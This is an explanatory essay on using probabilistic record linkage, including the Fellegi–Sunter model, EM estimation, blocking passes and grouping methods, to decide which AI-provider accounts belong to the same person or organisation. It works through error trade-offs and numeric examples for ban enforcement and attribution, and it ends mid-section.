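# Linking AI accounts to people and organisations: record linkage, its errors and its privacy costs

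## What it means to link an AI account to an actor

Record linkage is the statistical practice of deciding which records, in one file or several, describe the same person or organisation. A record is a set of fields about one subject, such as a hospital admission with a name, a date of birth and a postcode. Epidemiologists link admissions to death registers to learn which patients died, and census offices link government files to check who lives in a country. Linkage would be almost trivial if everyone had a single lifelong identity number, as people in a few places do. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Scandinavia, where hospitals, courts, tax offices, the military and schools all use the same personal number, and linkage produces almost no errors. Britain has one number for tax and others for health care,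 and its education data do not reliably include any of them. Linkers in such countries have to use names, birth dates and addresses, which people misspell, change or leave blank. Much of the theory of record linkage deals with these problems. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes the probabilistic branch of the method as identifying records of one entity "even when identifiers are incomplete or imperfect".

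Companies that sell access to AI models, and the cloud providers that rent out the computers those models run on, keep records of accounts but often want to know about actors. An account is one set of credentials with such a company, together with the data attached to it: an email address, a payment card, the devices and internet addresses it connects from, the times it is used, and the text of its requests. An actor is the person or organisation that controls an account or directs its use.

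Accounts and actors don't always match one to one. A person can open several accounts, or share one with others. A proxy service, which passes on other people's requests through accounts it controls, can put many unrelated people behind a single login. This last arrangement fits poorly with linkage theory, which normally assumes that each record describes one subject.

Counts of accounts are easily mistaken for counts of actors. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. They later refer to these as 832 actors, of whom 574 (69%) used AI to develop attack capabilities. If one group ran twenty of the accounts, both counts overstate the number of actors, and the percentage may be too high or too low. Similarly, someone who opened five accounts and had each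 one banned would count five times in the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic (2026) reports banning between January and June 2026.

No published work seems to have applied linkage theory directly to AI accounts so far, so applying it here is an inference from other fields. The closest work, *CortexCTI* (2026), applies record linkage to hostile actors, but it links names in reports rather than accounts. The system reads reports from rival security firms and decides whether two names, such as APT29 and Cozy Bear, refer to the same hacking group. It settles most cases with simple rules and uses a language model for the rest. It instructs the model to keep groups separate when they share only a sponsor, because one mistaken merge can combine many distinct groups into one.

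The arithmetic of record linkage also works for AI accounts, since a pair of accounts is a pair of records whatever the fields contain. Error rates from hospital records carry over less easily, because banned users have good reason to hide their identity and patients seldom try to.

### False matches and missed matches

Linkage errors are either false matches, which link records that belong to different actors, or missed matches, which fail to link records that belong to the same actor. Harron and colleagues explain that missed matches in health data come from typing errors, blank fields and details that change over time, such as addresses and married surnames. With AI accounts, two colleagues who connect from one office and pay with one company card could be mistaken for the same person. A match could be missed when someone gets a new card and a new laptop.

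To see how to measure both errors, suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts. They form 499,500 possible pairs, and in 240 of these the two accounts have the same actor. A program compares the two accounts in each pair and declares 200 links.

| Invented figures | Same actor in truth | Different actors in truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program declares a link | 180 | 20 (false matches) | 200 |
| Program declares no link | 60 (missed matches) | 499,240 | 499,300 |
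| Total | 240 | 499,260 | 499,500 |

Precision is the share of declared links that are correct, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Recall is the share of true links that the program finds, here 180 out of 240, or 75%. Health studies call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that declared no links would still classify 99.95% of the pairs correctly.

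Linkage involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Most linkage programs score every pair using match weights, which measure how much evidence each field adds, and declare a link when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches but misses more true ones, so the right setting depends on the purpose. Harron and colleagues note that a study comparing confirmed cases with controls needs reliable links, even if some true ones are missed, whereas a study of how common a disease is needs nearly all the true links.

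The hardest cell of the table for an AI company to fill in is the one with the 60 missed matches. Health researchers can sometimes check their links against a file where the true matches are known. A company has no such file for people who are evading it, so it cannot count the returning users it failed to notice. Harron and colleagues point out that a match rate helps only if you know how many records ought to link. If a company announced that it had caught 5,000 returning users, the public would still not know its recall.

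### Three claims inside "attribution"

If the program is right to link two accounts, the finding is only that they have one controller (common control). People call this "attribution", but they also use the word for two much larger findings: that the controller is a particular named person or organisation (identity), and that the named party is responsible for the conduct (responsibility).

This division adapts one by Lin, who in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates tracing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin starts with the machine because that is where the victim of an intrusion starts. An AI company already holds the accounts, so it first asks whether the same actor controls several of them.

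Lin's scenario shows how much the answers can differ. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. Its head, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained of problems with activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco. Perfect forensics would trace the attack from Karen's computer to George's, but would not establish whether to blame George, the crime group, Russia, China or Greece. Lin argues that assigning blame requires legal and political judgement as well as facts.

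The gap between common control and identity is less obvious, and for AI accounts it probably matters more. Someone's typing rhythm may be distinctive enough to show that one person carried out two intrusions. But without a database that links typing rhythms to names, Lin points out, investigators know only that it was the same person. Security firms routinely face this limit, though they can sometimes identify an organisation with confidence while remaining unsure about the individuals in it. In 2013, for example, the firm Mandiant reported on a Chinese espionage group it called APT1. It was confident in the online personas it had pieced together and much less confident in the real names behind them. But it had high confidence that the group was a particular unit of the Chinese military, because the two matched in mission, targets and location.

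AI companies also keep files on actors under their own labels. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) calls these actors Generative Threat Groups. Such a label can link several accounts whether or not anyone knows the actor's legal name.

Hedges in published findings tend to concern the actor's identity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one scam network as activity that "very likely originated in Cambodia" and another set of accounts as "likely" from China, but it states without qualification that the accounts in the scam network form a network. The grouping may well be sound, but like any linkage decision it has an error rate, and everything the company then says about the network depends on it.

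Doubt compounds along the chain. Take an illustrative case in which investigators put the chance of common control at 0.95. If the accounts do share a controller, they give 0.90 to the controller being a certain company. If it is that company, they give 0.90 to the company having directed the conduct, as opposed to, say, one employee acting alone. The chance that the whole accusation holds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77.

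The conclusion is wrong in almost a quarter of such cases, even though every step looked strong. In a hundred cases, about five would fail because the accounts had different controllers, nine or ten because investigators named the wrong company, and eight or nine because they named the right company but it had not directed the activity.

Multiplying the figures works only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true, as in the example. Investigators who estimate the three separately and then multiply can be badly wrong, because one fact can affect several steps. If a thief used stolen credentials, for instance, the identity and responsibility steps both fail. The last figure also differs in kind from the others, because two people can agree on every fact about an employee who misused a company account and still disagree about whether the company should answer for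 it, a disagreement that more log data will not settle.

### What a link is for

How much of the chain a provider needs depends on what it means to do with the result.

To keep a banned user out, a provider only has to establish common control, meaning that a new account has the same controller as one it closed. It can do this without knowing the user's name. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that it had missed a second ChatGPT account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI had closed the first account in June 2025. It discovered the second only after the perpetrator's name became public, so in this case common control was established from an identity that others had revealed.

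Adding up conduct across many sessions also requires establishing only common control of the accounts. An attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and request each in a fresh conversation. Tools that detect misuse across sessions assume a stable user identifier, so they depend on linkage. For instance, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that keeps a running list of the harmful capabilities each user ID has obtained and raises a flag when the list covers enough of a known attack. An attacker who splits the pieces between two accounts may avoid a flag on either. Isak and Dressman assume that attackers do not do this, and leave linking accounts through payment cards, devices and internet addresses to future work.

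Once a company refers a case to the police, the account holder's identity matters, because the police need a person to look for. A false match can send officers to the home of someone who has done nothing. Missed matches also do harm. When OpenAI closed the first Tumbler Ridge account, its test was whether a threat was credible and imminent. A reviewer applying that test sees only part of the evidence if the same person has also been writing from another, unlinked account.

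AI companies refuse service in some countries. To enforce these limits, a provider needs to know where a customer is or who owns it, which it can sometimes learn without knowing the name of anyone who uses the account. An internet address may be enough to locate an individual who makes no effort to hide, but companies are harder to place. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from restricted regions were still reaching its models, including through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The details on a subsidiary's account can all be true and still not link it to the restricted region, because that link is in an ownership record that the account does not contain.

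The remaining use of linking is to check whether a customer's compute, the amount of calculation it buys, exceeds a threshold above which a law imposes duties. A customer that rents through four subsidiaries can look like four smaller customers, each below the threshold. Adding up their purchases requires a link between the organisations and a rule for which purchases count towards which customer's total. A false match could push two unrelated firms over a threshold that neither has reached alone.

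## How the Fellegi–Sunter model scores a pair of records

Scoring pairs with match weights began in Canada with a study of families. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues linked 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 to a file of 114,471 marriages to assemble families from routine records. They hoped to use such links to trace how people exposed to low levels of radiation eventually died, and to study how genetic defects persist in a population.

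The details of the same couple often differed between the two files. Surnames were spelled differently, a first name on one record was the second name on the other, and some ages and birthplaces were wrong. About 10% of the links for live births contained such a discrepancy, and a program that required exact agreement would have missed them. Newcombe's program selected marriages in which both surnames sounded like those on the birth record, then calculated the odds that the two records referred to the same couple.

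Agreement is stronger evidence of a link when it is unlikely to happen by chance. If both records give Switzerland as the husband's birthplace and New Zealand as the wife's, that means much more than if both give British Columbia for husband and wife, which means little. Newcombe's group converted the odds to base-2 logarithms so that they could add up evidence from different fields. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a link become +4, odds of 16 to 1 against become −4, and a score of 10 is roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour.

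The program found about 98.3% of the possible links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false. In a sample with 2,174 genuine links, adding age to the fields compared cut the number of false matches due to poor identifying information from 26 to 4.

### Match weights

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave the method a general theory in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The theory starts from two probabilities for each field. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same actor, and the u-probability is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different actors. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage program Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For example, dates of birth with few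 errors might agree in 98% of true matches, which gives that field an m of 0.98. Two different people might share a surname one time in 200, which gives surname a u of 0.005.

A field that agrees adds a match weight of

log₂(m / u),

and a field that disagrees adds

log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)),

which is normally negative. Month of birth, an example from Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, shows the sizes involved. Two different people have the same birth month about one time in 12, so u is 0.083. If m is 0.9, agreement adds 3.4 and disagreement subtracts 3.2.

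The model adds the weights of all the fields to get a total, W. This is valid only if the fields are conditionally independent. Among pairs with the same actor, and separately among pairs with different actors, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more or less likely.

W measures only the evidence from the fields. Turning it into a probability requires a prior, the chance that a pair is a match before anyone compares its fields. Bayes' theorem then gives

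posterior odds = prior odds × 2^W

posterior probability = posterior odds / (1 + posterior odds).

The posterior probability that a pair is a match depends heavily on the prior. If only one pair in 1,000 is a match to begin with, even a weight as high as 10 gives a posterior probability of only about 50%. The prior shrinks as the number of accounts grows.

### The theorem about two thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions on a pair: link it, reject it, or leave it for clerical review, in which a trained person decides. The user sets two error rates in advance, the share of different-actor pairs that the rule may link and the share of same-actor pairs that it may reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, of all rules with those error rates, the one that leaves the fewest pairs for review ranks pairs by m/u and uses two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects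 pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

Kirkendall's *Weights in Computer Matching Applications and an Information Theoretic Point of View* works through a small example with three fields. The m and u values are 0.90 and 0.05 for surname, 0.85 and 0.10 for first name, and 0.95 and 0.45 for sex. Both error limits are 5%.

| Fields that agree | Total weight | Share of same-person pairs | Share of different-person pairs | Decision |
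|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname, first name, sex | 8.3 | 72.7% | 0.2% | Link |
| Surname, first name | 3.8 | 3.8% | 0.3% | Link |
| Surname, sex | 2.7 | 12.8% | 2.0% | Link |
| First name, sex | 0.9 | 8.1% | 4.3% | Review |
| Surname | −1.9 | 0.7% | 2.5% | Reject |
| First name | −3.6 | 0.4% | 5.2% | Reject |
| Sex | −4.8 | 1.4% | 38.5% | Reject |
| None | −9.3 | 0.1% | 47.0% | Reject |

Linking the three highest-scoring patterns wrongly links 2.5% of the different-person pairs. Linking the fourth as well would raise this to 6.8%, which is over the limit. Rejecting the four lowest-scoring patterns loses 2.6% of the same-person pairs, and rejecting a fifth would raise this to 10.7%. This leaves one pattern for a person to decide, in which first name and sex agree but surname does not.

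In the proof, each pattern that the rule links adds some true matches and uses up some of the permitted false ones. Ranking patterns by m/u, as in a likelihood-ratio test, gains the most true matches for each false one. A different rule with the same false-match rate would have to swap a pattern with a high ratio for one with a lower ratio, so it would leave more true matches undecided. The same reasoning works from the bottom of the table.

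The theorem sometimes requires deciding some borderline pairs at random to reach the permitted error rates exactly. In Kirkendall's example, this would mean randomly linking about 58% of the borderline pairs and rejecting about 30%, leaving only 12% for review. Kirkendall omits this random step, which is surely right whenever a link can cause someone to lose an account.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem limits the share of different-person pairs that are linked, not the share of links that are false. With an upper limit of 5%, the rule links at most 5% of different-person pairs, but its precision cannot be calculated without a prior, the share of all pairs that are matches. If one pair in 1,000 were a match, about 97% of the links in Kirkendall's example would be false. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their proof does not use priors, and that the result would change if the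 aim were to minimise total errors or some general measure of loss. An AI company deciding whether to close accounts probably cares about loss in that sense, because wrongly closing an account and missing a banned user do different amounts of harm.

Review isn't guaranteed to resolve uncertain pairs either. Resnick doubts that a reviewer can do better than the match weight without new information about the pair. A reviewer who looks at the same device and card data as the program may take longer and still be guessing.

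### Estimating m and u without known matches

To measure m and u directly, a linker would need to know which pairs match, which is what linkage is meant to find out. The linker can still get a good estimate of u from the share of random pairs in which a field agrees, because almost all random pairs in a large file belong to different actors. Estimating m is harder because matches are so rare. Splink's *Training rationale* gives the example of a billion random pairs that contain perhaps 1,000 matches.

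Fellegi and Sunter showed how to calculate the m- and u-probabilities from the files themselves. With three independent fields, a linker can count how often each field, each pair of fields and all three fields agree. These seven counts give seven equations for seven unknowns: three m-probabilities, three u-probabilities and the number of matches. Expectation-maximisation (EM) has since become the standard method, as *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) notes.

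EM starts from guesses for m, u and the share of matches, and improves them by repeating two steps. The expectation step uses the current values to calculate the probability that each pair is a match. The maximisation step counts each pair as that fraction of a match and re-estimates all three values. Winkler (2000) sets out these steps for fields that either agree or disagree in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*.

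Suppose four pairs currently have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two agree on surname. The four pairs count as 2.0 matches, of which 1.7 agree on surname, so the new m is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. They also count as 2.0 non-matches, of which 0.3 agree on surname, so the new u is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. The program recalculates the four probabilities with these values, then repeats both steps until the values stop changing. The procedure works without labels because pairs of records from the same actor tend to agree on many fields at once and other pairs on few, so the two kinds form separate clusters.

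EM can settle on a wrong answer. Winkler advises running it from several starting points and keeping the solution that fits best. Splink's developers get better results by using EM only for m. They take u from random pairs. To estimate the prior, they count the pairs that pass strict rules, such as exact agreement on name and date of birth, and guess what share of all matches those rules find. The guess need not be precise. If the true share is 80% and the user guesses 60% or 95%, the prior moves by less than half a unit of weight. To give EM enough matches, the developers run it on pairs that already agree on something, such as date of birth. That run can't estimate m for date of birth, so they get it from a second run on pairs that agree on name.

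A small set of known matches can be used to estimate m, the probability that a field agrees when two records truly match. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) describes how Harron's team treated hospital records that shared a hospital number or a National Health Service number as true matches, then measured how often the other fields disagreed. If year of birth disagreed in 5% of those pairs, its m would be 0.95.

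Either approach could go wrong for AI accounts in a way that hospital data would not reveal. EM does not guarantee that the pairs in the agreeing cluster belong to the same actor. If many customers share a home or an office, their pairs may end up in that cluster too. The estimates of m also depend on whose matches are in the data. A banned user has a reason to buy a new laptop, but a customer who keeps separate accounts for work and home does not. If a provider estimated m mostly from ordinary customers, it would probably overestimate m for banned users, and a new device would then count too heavily against a link.

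The model remains the usual choice. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) names Splink and fastLink as its most widely used implementations, and both rely on EM. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) reports that Germany's statistical office uses Splink and that versions of the Fellegi–Sunter model still generally do best in comparisons. But the results can be poor when the fields carry too little information. In a test on Italian survey records in *FlexRL* (2026), fastLink found 467 of 898 true links and declared 850 false ones. That was one run on one region with the default decision rule, so it is weak evidence about which program is best, but it shows that fitting the model to a file won't make up for uninformative fields.

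### Near-agreement, rare values and blanks

So far each field has either agreed or disagreed, so "Steele" and "Steel" would count as completely different names. Sayers and colleagues instead measure how similar two names are by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. One edit in a six-letter name gives a similarity of 0.83, so they set the field's ratio 83% of the way from its value for disagreement to its value for agreement. In their example, disagreement on surname multiplies the odds by 0.07 and full agreement multiplies them by 3.8, so "Steele" and "Steel" multiply them by about 3.2.

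Alternatively, a field can have several levels of agreement, each with its own m and u. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* uses cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.7 on a similarity score for names, but requires exact agreement on most other fields. A provider could treat internet addresses similarly, with one level for identical addresses and a lower one for addresses on the same local network.

Agreement on a rare value gets more weight than agreement on a common one. If a fraction f of people have a certain surname, both records show it in about f of the same-person pairs but only f² of the different-person pairs, so the ratio is 1/f. In Fellegi and Sunter's derivation, spelling errors reduce both figures by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. Agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has adds log₂(100) = 6.6 to the pair's score, and agreement on one that one person in 100,000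 has adds 16.6. People with common surnames are therefore harder to link by name. Winkler obtains these value-specific weights by adjusting the general surname weight after EM has finished, because estimating them all within EM would take far more computation.

The same adjustment seems essential for internet addresses. Thousands of students may connect through one university address, while a home connection may serve two people. A single average u for "same address" would greatly overstate the evidence linking two students and understate the evidence from a shared home connection.

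If a field is blank on either record, Fellegi and Sunter give it a weight of zero. Their formulas assume that blanks are equally common in matches and non-matches. That is reasonable when a clerk leaves a field out, but less so when a user blocks device tracking on purpose, because someone who does that on one account may well do it on another.

### A worked example with two accounts

In this example, which uses invented figures, two accounts at an AI company share a device fingerprint, a combination of browser and hardware settings that helps to tell one device from another. They also used the same internet (IP) address in the same week and have the same billing surname, but they pay with different cards.

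| Field (invented figures) | m | u | Ratio | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same device fingerprint | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 | 9.23 |
| Same IP address in one week | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Same billing surname | 0.7 | 0.002 | 350 | 8.45 |
| Different payment cards | | | 0.6 | −0.74 |
| All four fields | | | 1.26 × 10⁸ | 26.91 |

The card ratio is 0.6 because two accounts held by the same actor use different cards 60% of the time, while accounts held by different actors nearly always do. Different cards therefore count only slightly against a link.

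Suppose the company has about 100 million accounts, and that each has on average one other account with the same actor. The chance that a random pair matches is then about 1 in 100 million. Multiplying this prior by the evidence ratio gives

10⁻⁸ × 1.26 × 10⁸ = 1.26,

or posterior odds of 1.26 to 1. The posterior probability is 1.26/2.26, about 56%. Evidence of 126 million to one has produced little better than an even chance. Without the IP address, the posterior would be only 0.13%.

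### When fields agree for the same reason

The calculation assumed that the three shared fields were independent, so it multiplied their u-probabilities. That puts the chance that two different actors agree on all three at

0.001 × 0.0005 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. But relatives often share a computer, an internet connection and a surname, and for them agreement on all three is quite likely.

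Out of 100 million accounts, an average of 0.1 belong to a different actor but agree with a typical account on all three fields by coincidence. If each customer also has three relatives with accounts, and 30% of those accounts agree with the customer's on all three fields, the average rises by 0.9 to 1.0. The joint u is then ten times larger, at one in 100 million. For the same pair of records, the evidence ratio falls to 1.26 × 10⁷, the posterior odds to 0.126, and the posterior probability from 56% to about 11%.

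Dependence between fields in true matches can have the opposite effect. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) notes that one cause can make several fields disagree at once in a true match. For example, someone trying to hide might change device, connection and billing name together, while others might change none of them. Under independence, 21% of same-actor pairs agree on all three fields (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). With the strongest possible dependence, this would be 50%, since the IP address agrees only half the time. The posterior would then be about 23% even with the larger u. Assuming independence can therefore make a link look too strong or too weak, though probably too strong for accounts in one household.

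Names and sex are the usual example of dependence between fields in ordinary files. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* points out that two different people have the same sex about half the time, but almost certainly do if both are called Mary. Sayers and colleagues think the independence assumption is likely to fail in practice, and Splink's developers say it is rarely true.

Whether this matters depends on how linkers use the score. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledged that without independence the weights could no longer be interpreted as probabilities, but they believed that linkage itself would be "quite robust" if the files contained enough identifying information. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) offers some support for this, describing a 2019 comparison in which modelling dependence improved accuracy when the fields discriminated poorly but made little difference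 when they discriminated well.

That is reassuring for a researcher who only needs most true matches to score above most false ones, but less so in the case of the two accounts above. Each field they share discriminates well, but the prior is so low that the pair ends up near even odds, where a factor of ten in the odds changes the decision. A company that treats "56%" or "99%" as the probability that a customer is a banned user needs that probability to be right, as well as the ranking.

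### What corrections for dependence need

The simplest correction is to merge or drop associated fields. *FlexRL* includes a check that recommends this when it finds an association, as it did between occupation and sex in its Italian data. Dropping the surname from the two-account example would leave a posterior of 0.36%, so the company would avoid counting the evidence of a shared household twice but would no longer link the accounts.

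Merging the fields keeps more of the evidence. The company would treat "same device, address and surname" as one field and measure its joint u directly, but this takes a very large sample because agreement on all three is so rare. Splink's example code draws ten million random pairs. If the joint u were one in 100 million, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.1 pairs of different people who agree on all three, and the company would need a billion pairs to expect ten. Someone would then have to work out which of the agreeing pairs were relatives and which were one person with two accounts.

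Statistical models can keep the fields separate and estimate how they interact. Log-linear models, the most common choice, predict how many pairs show each pattern of agreement and include terms for fields that tend to agree together. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) plot the correlations that the independence model does not explain, then add terms for the important ones. On a county health department's patient registry, their model fitted the data better than one that assumed independence. Winkler also proposes adding only a few interactions to EM, because each one increases the computation.

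Resnick's method gives every pair of fields an "odds adjuster", which changes the estimated chance that both agree in a non-match. It needs no labelled matches. Resnick tested it on simulated data that included records imitating members of one household. The independence model already explained most of the variation in true match rates (R² = 0.968), and the adjusters raised R² slightly, to 0.974. Neither figure measures the model's error on the household pairs alone.

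Resnick also warns against fitting too many parameters, which is easy to do with few fields. Four fields that each agree or disagree can form 16 patterns, which give 15 independent counts once the total is known. The independence model uses nine parameters: four m-probabilities, four u-probabilities and the share of matches. Adding an adjuster for each of the six pairs of fields brings the number to 15. The model then has as many parameters as there are independent counts, so a good fit is no evidence that it is correct. It also can't take on more parameters to model dependence among true matches.

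Labelled pairs would ease this problem. The 2019 comparison in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* used manually reviewed pairs to work out which fields depended on each other. An AI company could do the same by asking a sample of customers whether they share a household, although people evading a ban are unlikely to answer truthfully.

A perfect estimate of the joint u would lower the posterior to its proper level, but it would not show whether a particular pair of accounts belonged to one person or to two relatives. To tell these cases apart, the company needs either a field that usually differs between household members but stays the same for one person, such as typing rhythm, or a record of both accounts in use at the same moment on different devices.

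## How pairs are selected and grouped into actors

The 100 million accounts in the example above form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, too many to score. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores roughly 250,000 pairs a second, which would need more than 600 years to score them all. Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

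Linkers avoid most of this work by blocking, which means comparing only pairs that agree on something, such as a postcode or a payment card. As *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* notes, a single requirement rarely removes enough pairs without excluding many true matches. Linkers therefore usually run several passes, each with a different requirement.

### Blocking passes in a census

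The Australian Bureau of Statistics linked a sample of its 2006 census to the 2011 census without using names or addresses. Its *Blocking and Linking Strategy Used in the ACLD* lists 12 linking passes, and its *Linkage Rates, True and False Links* estimates how many links in each pass were false.

| Pass | What both records had to share | Links accepted | Estimated share false |
|---|---|---|---|
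| 1 | Age, sex, birthday, Indigenous status, very small area | 544,925 | 0% (assumed) |
| 4 | Sex, birthday, Indigenous status, medium-sized area | 62,570 | 15.9% |
| 5 | Sex, birthday, Indigenous status, broad area | 87,248 | 19.8% |
| 9 | Small area | 50,007 | 21.4% |

Pass 1 produced 68% of the links, but it could not find people who had moved to another neighbourhood between the censuses. Passes 4 and 5 could find many of them by searching wider areas, and pass 9 could find people whose birthday was missing or wrong on one form. Looser requirements also accept more pairs of different people whose details match by chance, which probably explains the higher false-link rates. The false-link rate of zero for pass 1 is uncertain because the bureau reviewed only 30 of those links.

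*Australian Census Longitudinal Dataset, Methodology and Quality Assessment, 2006-2011* (2013) explains that the bureau estimated m and u separately for each pass because every pair in a pass agrees on that pass's blocking fields. An AI company that estimated m and u separately for pairs sharing an internet address would account for some of the dependence between address and surname within households.

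In the 2011 linkage, records that the bureau linked in one pass were left out of later passes, so a passable early match could prevent a better one. *Linking Death registrations to the 2016 Census, 2016-17* describes how the bureau later included every record in every probabilistic pass and assessed all the possible links together. An AI company would need to do the same, because if accounts dropped out after their first link, the program could never connect a third account to the same actor.

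### Pairs that no pass selects

*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* uses two records of one woman, Salomea Skłodowska and Marie Curie, to illustrate the main weakness of blocking. The records have no name in common, so a pass based on names would not select the pair. A pair that is not selected gets no score, so lowering the threshold cannot recover it.

With accounts, the passes might select pairs that share a payment card, a device or an internet address. If someone changed all three after a ban, no pass would pair their old and new accounts, so the program would never compare the typing rhythm or the wording of requests that might have linked them.

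A company that measures recall only on the pairs it compared will miss these losses. If the passes select 90% of the true pairs and the program links 90% of those, recall is 81%, but the company would measure 90%.

More passes can find more matches, but they can also add many pairs to compare. The U.S. Census Bureau used ten passes to look for duplicates in its 2000 census, starting with pairs that shared a phone number. A pass on internet addresses might include a university where 10,000 accounts share one address, and those accounts alone form about 50 million pairs. A company could exclude addresses shared by many accounts, but it would then miss banned users whose only connection to their old account is one of those addresses.

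A third record can connect two records that the program failed to match. A record for "Marie Skłodowska" would share a first name with Marie Curie and a surname with Salomea Skłodowska. If the program linked it to both, all three could end up in one group.

### How one false link merges two groups

Most linkage programs form groups by following links. If account A links to B and B links to C, all three go into one group, even if nobody compared A with C. This rule is called transitive closure, and the groups it produces are connected components.

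The rule can make a single false link very costly. Suppose one actor controls 50 accounts and another controls 200, and a program has grouped both sets correctly. It then wrongly links one of the 50 to one of the 200. The two groups merge, and the program now claims that each of the 50 accounts has the same actor as each of the 200. That creates

50 × 200 = 10,000

false pair claims. Only one of them is a direct link, but *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains that evaluations of grouped records count indirect links as well.

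Before the merge, the program assigned 21,125 pairs of accounts to the same actor (1,225 among the 50 accounts and 19,900 among the 200), all correctly. After the merge, it assigns 31,125, and precision falls from 100% to 68%. Checking only the direct links would miss most of this drop, because connecting 250 accounts takes at least 249 links and only one is wrong, so at least 99.6% of them are correct.

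Counting pairs gives large groups a lot of influence, so *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* uses a measure that counts each misplaced record once. That is probably closer to what matters when a company closes accounts. If the actor with 50 accounts is a fraudster and the company bans the whole group, 200 accounts lose service by mistake, even though there are 10,000 wrong pairs.

Researchers have seen groups collapse in this way on real data. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tried to find Bitcoin addresses with the same owner. Bitcoin payments often return change to a new address that the payer controls, so identifying that address links it to the one that paid. The researchers accepted a link only if their model gave it a probability of about 99% or more, a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Even so, one group grew to 223.9 million addresses and absorbed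 113 of the 273 exchanges, gambling sites and other services that the researchers knew to be separate.

False links often come from records that contain little information. Pavani and colleagues give the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, and a third record with the same name but no address or phone number. The third record doesn't conflict with either restaurant, so a program may link it to both and treat all three records as one restaurant. An account with no payment card and a widely shared internet address could cause the same kind of error.

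### Stricter rules for forming groups

The Bitcoin researchers fixed most of the problem by also using evidence that two groups were separate. When their model predicted with high confidence that a payment between two groups was an ordinary payment and not change, the program did not merge them. Mergers between known services then fell to seven, though there were 60 when the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of 1%. An AI company could similarly use simultaneous activity on different devices to help separate people, but not organisations, because an organisation's employees often work at the same time.

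Before merging two groups, Pavani and colleagues' program picks up to three typical records from each and compares them across the groups. A single bad score blocks the merge. In the example of 50 and 200 accounts, nine comparisons could prevent 10,000 false claims. On a set of records about places, F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 with transitive closure and 0.97 with the check.

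They also advise that transitive closure is safe when precision starts above 0.9, but on their own place records it lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.72. The Bitcoin study suggests that file size matters too, since even a tiny error rate produces many false links when there are enough pairs.

Other methods use the pattern of links around each record. Leiden and Louvain, two algorithms that find communities in networks, tend to keep densely linked records together and cut a lone link between two dense groups. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* tested both on 6.9 million South African laboratory records, and each took two to three minutes to run. Compared with transitive closure, the best version of Leiden reduced the rate of missed matches by 58% and the rate of false matches by 17.5%. Most of the improvement came from keeping weaker links inside dense groups.

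That could cause errors with accounts. Relatives or colleagues who share devices, cards and internet addresses form dense groups. Someone evading a ban who reuses only one detail at a time leaves a thin chain of links, which these algorithms may cut. Leiden and Louvain also need some known matches for tuning, and an AI company has few known matches for people who are hiding their identity.

### Why one-to-one matching fails for accounts

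People linking two files often allow each record at most one link to a record in the other file. This suits a pair of censuses, since each person should appear once in each. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that the Fellegi–Sunter rule does not enforce this limit, and describes a step that does, by choosing the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight.

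Suppose record A1 scores 10 with B1 and 9 with B2, while A2 scores 9 with B1 and 2 with B2. Taking the best pair first links A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, for a total score of 12. Linking A1 to B2 and A2 to B1 gives 18, so the program selects those links.

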